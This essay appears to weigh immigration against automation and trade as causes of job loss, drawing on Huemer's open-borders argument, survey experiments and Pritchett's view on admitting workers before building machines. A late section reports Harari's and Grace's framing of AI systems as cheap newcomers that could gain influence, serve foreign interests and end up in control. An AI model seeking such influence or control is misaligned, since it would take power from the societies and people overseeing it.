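People who support free trade but not free migration often say that migrants, unlike goods, change a society. Bryan Caplan replies that trade and technology have changed society far more than immigration has. If the United States had never traded, he argues, manufacturing would still have shrunk but would employ many more people. The old industrial towns would be doing better, and working-class people would probably drink less and take fewer drugs. Cars, contraception and the internet changed daily life even more. Caplan thinks people accept these changes because they are used to them and could not reverse them without tyranny over their fellow citizens, but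 worry about the effects of immigration because they can still imagine stopping it.

Caplan is right that migrants are not the only cause of social change. But someone could accept this and conclude that governments should have paid more attention to the effects of trade and technology. Caplan believes that migration, trade and technology have all been good for society on balance, but admits he is guessing about the last two. A country can also reasonably think harder about changes it can still control, such as the number of visas it issues each year, than about those it can't undo, such as the invention of the car.

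### Starving Marvin

In *Is There a Right to Immigrate?* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that governments have no right to keep out ordinary people looking for a better life. He imagines a starving man, Marvin, walking to a market where people would sell him bread. Sam stops him by force, and Marvin goes home and dies. Sam did not cause Marvin's hunger, but he did more than fail to help, because Marvin would have eaten if Sam had left him alone.

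Huemer thinks governments treat migrants as Sam treats Marvin. Many employers would hire them, but armed guards keep them away. He concludes that excluding ordinary migrants violates their rights without a special justification, which must be strong because the harm is serious.

He then asks whether competition for jobs is such a justification. In his example, Huemer and a man called Bob are the only candidates for a job, and Bob would accept lower pay. Huemer may not tie Bob up on the day of the interview, at least if Bob needs the job as much as Huemer does. Sam likewise may not stop Marvin on the grounds that Marvin might buy the last cheap loaf and leave Sam's daughter to pay slightly more for another.

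The figures for the invented country fit this comparison fairly well. Native workers together lose $13,500 a year for each migrant who arrives, and a migrant whom the government turns away loses $37,500. Banning a robot harms its owner and customers but not the robot itself.

One weakness of Huemer's argument is that governments are allowed to do many things that Sam is not. Sam cannot tax Marvin or require him to have a licence to sell bread, but most people think a government can. Someone can therefore condemn Sam and still believe that a government may control who enters its territory. To refute that position, Huemer needs to show that a government's authority does not extend to harming innocent outsiders to protect its citizens' wages. Many people will find that plausible, but it does not follow from the story about Marvin.

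The political philosopher David Miller, replying in 2010 to a similar argument, distinguished between coercing people and preventing them from doing one particular thing. A German engineer whom the United States turns away can still live well in Germany or apply to Canada, whereas Marvin has nowhere else to buy food. Huemer's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to people who cannot live decently where they are than to people who already have good options.

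Huemer accepts that a government may use force to prevent something much worse. He discusses Brian Barry's prediction that a billion people would move to the United States if it opened its borders, and that public services and liberal democracy would collapse. Huemer considers the figure far too high. If Barry were right, the danger would justify limiting immigration, but the limit would depend on how many people the country's institutions could absorb, not on whether wages fell.

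### Neighbours and voters

A migrant who takes a job also becomes a neighbour and may become a voter. Amar Bhidé, a libertarian business scholar writing for Project Syndicate in 2019, calls the economic case for free trade strong and straightforward. He finds the case for immigration just as compelling but "far more complicated", and wants receiving countries to acknowledge the risks. Rasmusen points out that immigrants, unlike foreign exporters, can vote on the taxes they pay and the services they receive.

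Suppose the 90,000 native workers in the invented country split 52 to 48 percent between two parties. If all 10,000 migrants became citizens and voted, they would reverse the result only if more than 68 percent of them backed the losing party. So migrants can change who governs, but only if they are numerous and fairly united. A government can also make them wait some years before they vote, although Walzer's objection to permanent guest workers limits how long.

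Unlike machines and imports, migrants can become voters, but this supports exclusion less clearly than it first seems to. People who move within a country also vote in their new town, raise rents and change its character, and hardly anyone would let the town keep them out. So anyone who would restrict only foreigners needs a reason other than these changes, such as a citizen's right to live anywhere in the country. Technology can also shift political power without giving anyone a vote, for instance if the owners of profitable machines spend part of their gains on lobbying.

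Miller makes a related argument about culture. As Huemer summarises it, citizens have an interest in controlling how their culture develops, which requires limiting outside influence. Huemer replies with the example of a Christian neighbourhood whose residents are converting to Buddhism or selling their homes to Buddhists. A Christian who dislikes this may not destroy statues of the Buddha or force Buddhist buyers to stay away. A majority vote would not give the Christians a right to keep Buddhists out either.

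This shows that an interest in preserving a culture does not justify every way of protecting it, but the interest may still count for something. People in a small country whose language few outsiders speak could reasonably worry that a very large inflow of migrants would make the language disappear from shops and workplaces. Huemer doubts that American culture is in danger, and notes that people buy Coca-Cola in more than 200 countries and watch American films everywhere. But the popularity of American films abroad is weak evidence of how life in an American town changes when many people arrive at once.

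The best way to address concern for culture is to control the pace of immigration and teach new arrivals the language. The same concern applies to technology, so if a government may limit migration to protect a language, it may also require television channels or AI systems to use that language.

### What citizens owe each other

Citizens may owe each other more than they owe outsiders, because they share institutions and pay for each other's schools and pensions. Huemer accepts such special duties but denies that they permit force against outsiders. In his view, a father should feed his own daughter before a stranger's child, but he may not lower the price she pays for food by forcibly stopping the other child from buying it.

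Using this duty to tell the three causes apart has a further problem. If the government owes the packer protection against a migrant because the packer is a citizen, it seems to owe the same protection against a robot, since the same citizen suffers the same loss. The employer who wants to hire the migrant is probably a citizen too.

A government has special duties to the native buyers and owners who gain from a machine, as well as to the workers it displaces, while most of the benefit of migration goes to the migrants. Someone who gives outsiders little weight can therefore accept the machine and refuse the migrant without contradiction. But this position conflicts with the common defence of free trade on the grounds that it lifts foreign workers out of poverty.

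### When the replacement is a person

Nobody can discard a migrant the way a firm scraps a robot it no longer needs. The Swiss writer Max Frisch remarked in 1965 that his country had called for workers and human beings had come. Migrants fall ill, start families and grow old, and after some years they have friends and habits that make it cruel to send them away.

A migrant's interests are therefore a reason to admit them, but after they arrive, those interests add to the country's obligations. A government that admits a worker takes on responsibility for a person, possibly for life, so it has good reason to decide carefully how many people to admit and on what terms. But these obligations are a poor reason to prefer a robot to a migrant, because the migrant would usually rather have them met imperfectly than stay at home.

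Huemer similarly argues that a government worried about the cost of public services should not exclude migrants if a less harmful measure would solve the problem. If a charity gives free food to every poor person in the market, its director may stop giving food to Marvin when money runs short, but may not keep him from entering the market to buy his own. A government could likewise ask migrants to pay more tax or give up some benefits. Huemer leaves open whether such terms would be fair.

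### Limits on all three

The argument from consistency can also run in reverse. Someone who is sure that the government may protect the packer from a migrant could conclude that it may also protect the packer from robots and imports. Consistency requires only that like cases be treated alike, so it cannot alone determine whether the government may protect the packer from all three or from none.

Few people who want to protect workers propose a total ban on labour-saving machines, which would be consistent but very harmful, since almost everything people own would cost more. They are more likely to want slower change, and the case for that is better. Lehr and Restrepo found that temporary taxes on automation and Chinese imports would have helped the affected workers at a modest cost to everyone else. A critic of immigration could likewise ask for a limit on arrivals that rises over ten years.

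However, delay costs a migrant much more than it costs a buyer. If the government keeps out a robot for five years, the packer is $50,000 better off. Using the savings from the original factory example, buyers and owners lose $75,000, but the loss is usually spread so widely that few would notice. If the government keeps out a migrant who would have gained $37,500 a year, one person, who may be very poor, loses $187,500. So slowing migration requires a better reason than slowing automation or trade, even if slowing all three is reasonable. A temporary charge would also cost the migrant less than a delay.

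### How people judge the same job loss

Several survey experiments have tested whether people treat different causes of job loss alike. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) showed Americans a news story about a garment factory with 900 workers. In six versions the factory was about to close, each for a different reason, and in a seventh it was not. The 5,685 people in the final sample then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, help the workers financially or restrict clothing imports.

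| Reason for the closure | Share who wanted to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| No closure | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| Automation | 14% |
| Falling demand | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses | 29% |

The gap between automation and trade is not strong evidence of inconsistency, because limiting imports is an obvious response to trade but an odd one to robots, and respondents had no option to limit automation. The comparison between France and Cambodia is more revealing. The two stories differed by one word and described the same loss, but support for import limits was six percentage points higher when the jobs went to Cambodia. Some respondents may have assumed that Cambodian factories treat workers badly and thought the competition unfair, which would explain why mentioning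 abuses made no further difference.

Financial help was the most popular choice overall, but support for it fell when trade caused the loss. Support clearly rose only when the cause was bad management. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward incompetent managers with a tariff, and conclude that people care about the cause of a loss as well as its size.

In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) did let people choose limits on automation. In 2020 they showed 3,154 Americans an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In different versions, the company had either replaced workers with technology or moved their jobs, and the technology or new location was American or foreign. Respondents rated their support for three policies from 0 to 100. The table shows the share of each group's total support that went to each policy, before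 a small adjustment for the survey date.

| Cause of the layoffs | Unemployment benefits | Tariffs on cars | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Foreign technology | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

People put more weight on limiting automation when the technology was foreign, although the robots did the same work in both cases. Total support for government action was also highest when the jobs moved abroad. Chaudoin and Mangini think many Americans want their country to be self-sufficient. A tariff serves that aim, while a limit on American robots could weaken an industry the country leads.

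The differences are only two or three percentage points, but this may understate the effect because more than a third of respondents could not identify the cause of the layoffs afterwards. The experiment suggests that people care at least as much about whether a cause is foreign as about whether it is a machine.

Whether people prefer workers to be replaced by humans or robots depends on whose job is at stake. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) ran 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, reported in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*. Some participants imagined a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots, while others imagined that they were the staff (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019). Of those who imagined other people losing their jobs, 67 percent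 preferred human replacements, compared with 40 percent of those who imagined losing their own (Reynolds, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 2019).

Losing a job to another person hurts people's self-esteem more than losing it to a robot, because they compare themselves with other people more than with machines. But they expect robots to do more damage to their future income. TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports the same pattern among people who had recently lost their jobs.

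The observers' view fits a moral point in favour of migrants, since when a person takes the job, somebody still earns a living from it. The workers' view is understandable, but wounded pride seems a weak reason to deny someone else a job. But the replacements in these studies were simply new employees, so the results may not carry over to migrants. Neither Di Tella and Rodrik nor Chaudoin and Mangini described a migrant taking a job, so all three experiments test the fourth premise only indirectly.

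Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, found that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it, and that they respond to the threat by supporting policies against outsiders. Wu's earlier *Misattributed blame* argues that workers often blame the wrong cause. But correcting this mistake may not change their minds. When the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people in three studies that automation threatened jobs much more than other causes did, their views on immigration and trade stayed the same (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019).

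If machines leave fewer jobs, a worker may reasonably want to restrict immigration so that fewer people compete for those that remain. But firms often buy more machines when migrants leave, as American tomato growers did in the 1960s. People also care about job losses from automation. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, surveyed 3,500 Americans, who saw a greater role for politicians in preventing layoffs from automation and offshoring than in preventing layoffs from ordinary bankruptcies.

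### AI systems as immigrants

In 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari turned the comparison around and described AI systems as immigrants. In a speech at Davos, recorded in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be millions of AIs that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. But people who oppose human immigration fear that immigrants will take jobs, change the culture and be politically disloyal. Harari doubts that this is true of all human immigrants and thinks it will "definitely be true" of AI.

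Katja Grace (2026), in *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, argues that advanced AI is the immigration of "the conservative nightmare", in which a society lets in new agents because they are cheap, although it suspects that they do not share its values. They undercut local wages, gain influence and end up in control. Grace takes no position on whether this describes human immigrants, but she thinks it describes AI well. She thinks AI is worse in some respects, because its values could be far stranger than any foreigner's and its numbers far larger.

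Harari and Grace both argue that, to be consistent, someone who would exclude people for these reasons has at least as much reason to restrict AI. Harari accuses the United States of doing the opposite by urging other countries to close their borders to people but open them wide to American AI.

The comparison is weakest on income. A migrant earns a wage, spends much of it locally and keeps the rest, whereas the payment for an AI system goes to the company that supplies it. In this respect, AI from abroad is most like the Czech commuters in Bavaria, who spent their pay at home and displaced native workers almost one for one. AI adds even less to local spending than they did, because it buys nothing.

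AI can also arrive much faster than migrants. The boatlift of 1980 added 7 percent to Miami's workforce within months, which was exceptional, but the number of copies of an AI system that a company can run is limited mainly by chips and electricity. The price of AI can fall below what a person needs to live on, which a migrant's wage cannot. If AI could do the packer's old job for $5,000 a year, no person could live on a wage low enough to compete. Miami's experience therefore gives workers who face AI little reassurance.

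How a migrant and an AI system differ in their effect on taxes depends on who owns the AI. Suppose everyone pays 30 percent of their wages in tax. When a displaced packer moves from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job, the government loses $3,000. A migrant who took the old job would pay $15,000, though part or all of that would go on services for the migrant. An AI system pays no income tax and needs no school or pension. If it costs the firm $35,000, the firm saves $15,000, and a 20 percent tax on that saving would replace the lost $3,000. If a foreign supplier charges $49,000 for the system, the same tax raises only $200, and most of the income goes abroad, where the government can't tax it.

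Political influence is harder to compare. A migrant who becomes a citizen has one vote and lives under the laws it helps to make. AI systems have no votes, but they can talk to millions of people at once. Harari expects them to be loyal to a company or government across the ocean, probably in the United States or China. He also asks whether countries will recognise AIs as legal persons, and points out that social media bots have acted much like persons for at least ten years. Anyone who worries that immigrants will vote the wrong way has more reason to worry about AI systems, because their influence isn't limited to one vote each.

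Moral standing separates AI from migrants most clearly. Harari says there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", and Grace thinks AIs probably are not conscious. If they are right, a government that keeps out an AI system does not harm it as Sam harms Marvin. The losses fall on its suppliers and customers, as with any machine, so Huemer's case for open borders does not support open borders for AI. If AI systems turned out to have feelings, their interests would have to be weighed along with their effect on wages.

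Someone can therefore welcome immigrants and still want strict limits on AI. Immigrants share most human needs, and exclusion can ruin their lives. But the metaphor could also mislead people into thinking of actual immigrants as an invading force. Harari compares AI with the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, in a traditional story, came to defend Britain and then took it over. That is an unfair picture of people who come to pick fruit or nurse the sick.

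### Admitting people before building machines

In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the development economist Lant Pritchett argued that rich countries should admit foreign workers before building machines to do the same jobs. Firms are developing driverless trucks partly because they cannot find enough drivers. Many people in poor countries would gladly drive trucks in the United States for several times what they earn now, but the law keeps them out. On this view, much automation is a costly way around a shortage that governments created.

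The invented country shows how this could happen. Without migrants, the wage is $51,500, so a firm gains by buying a machine that costs $51,000 a year. With migrants, the wage is $50,000, so the firm would hire a person instead. The closed border therefore leads the firm to use $51,000 worth of resources a year for work that a migrant could have done, when the world would have lost only the $12,500 a year that the migrant produces at home. The engineers who designed the machine could also have worked on something that people cannot already do, such as curing a disease.

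Pritchett's argument depends on giving migrants' gains substantial weight. One objection to it is that inventions last. A driverless truck that costs too much today may be cheap in 20 years, and people everywhere could then use it, including in the countries that migrants would have left. Rich countries are also ageing, as are many poorer ones, so the supply of willing migrants may not last for ever. These are reasons to keep paying for research, but they do not require a government to keep workers out in the meantime.

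AI could change the calculation. If an AI system can do a job for $5,000 a year, using it takes fewer resources than hiring a migrant who would give up $12,500 of work at home. The migrant wouldn't gain by moving either, because no employer would pay more than $5,000 for the job. Pritchett's case is therefore stronger for work that still needs a person on site, such as care for the elderly or building repairs, than for office work that software can do.

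Admitting migrants is also harder to reverse than automating. A firm can stop using a machine when a better option appears, but people who have settled have a claim to stay. Pritchett has long favoured large temporary work programmes, which would let a country adjust the number of migrant workers. They would also recreate the class of permanent outsiders that Walzer objects to, unless workers who stay for many years can become citizens. A country that follows Pritchett's advice should therefore expect some migrant truck drivers to stay after driverless trucks replace them, and to need the same help as other displaced workers.
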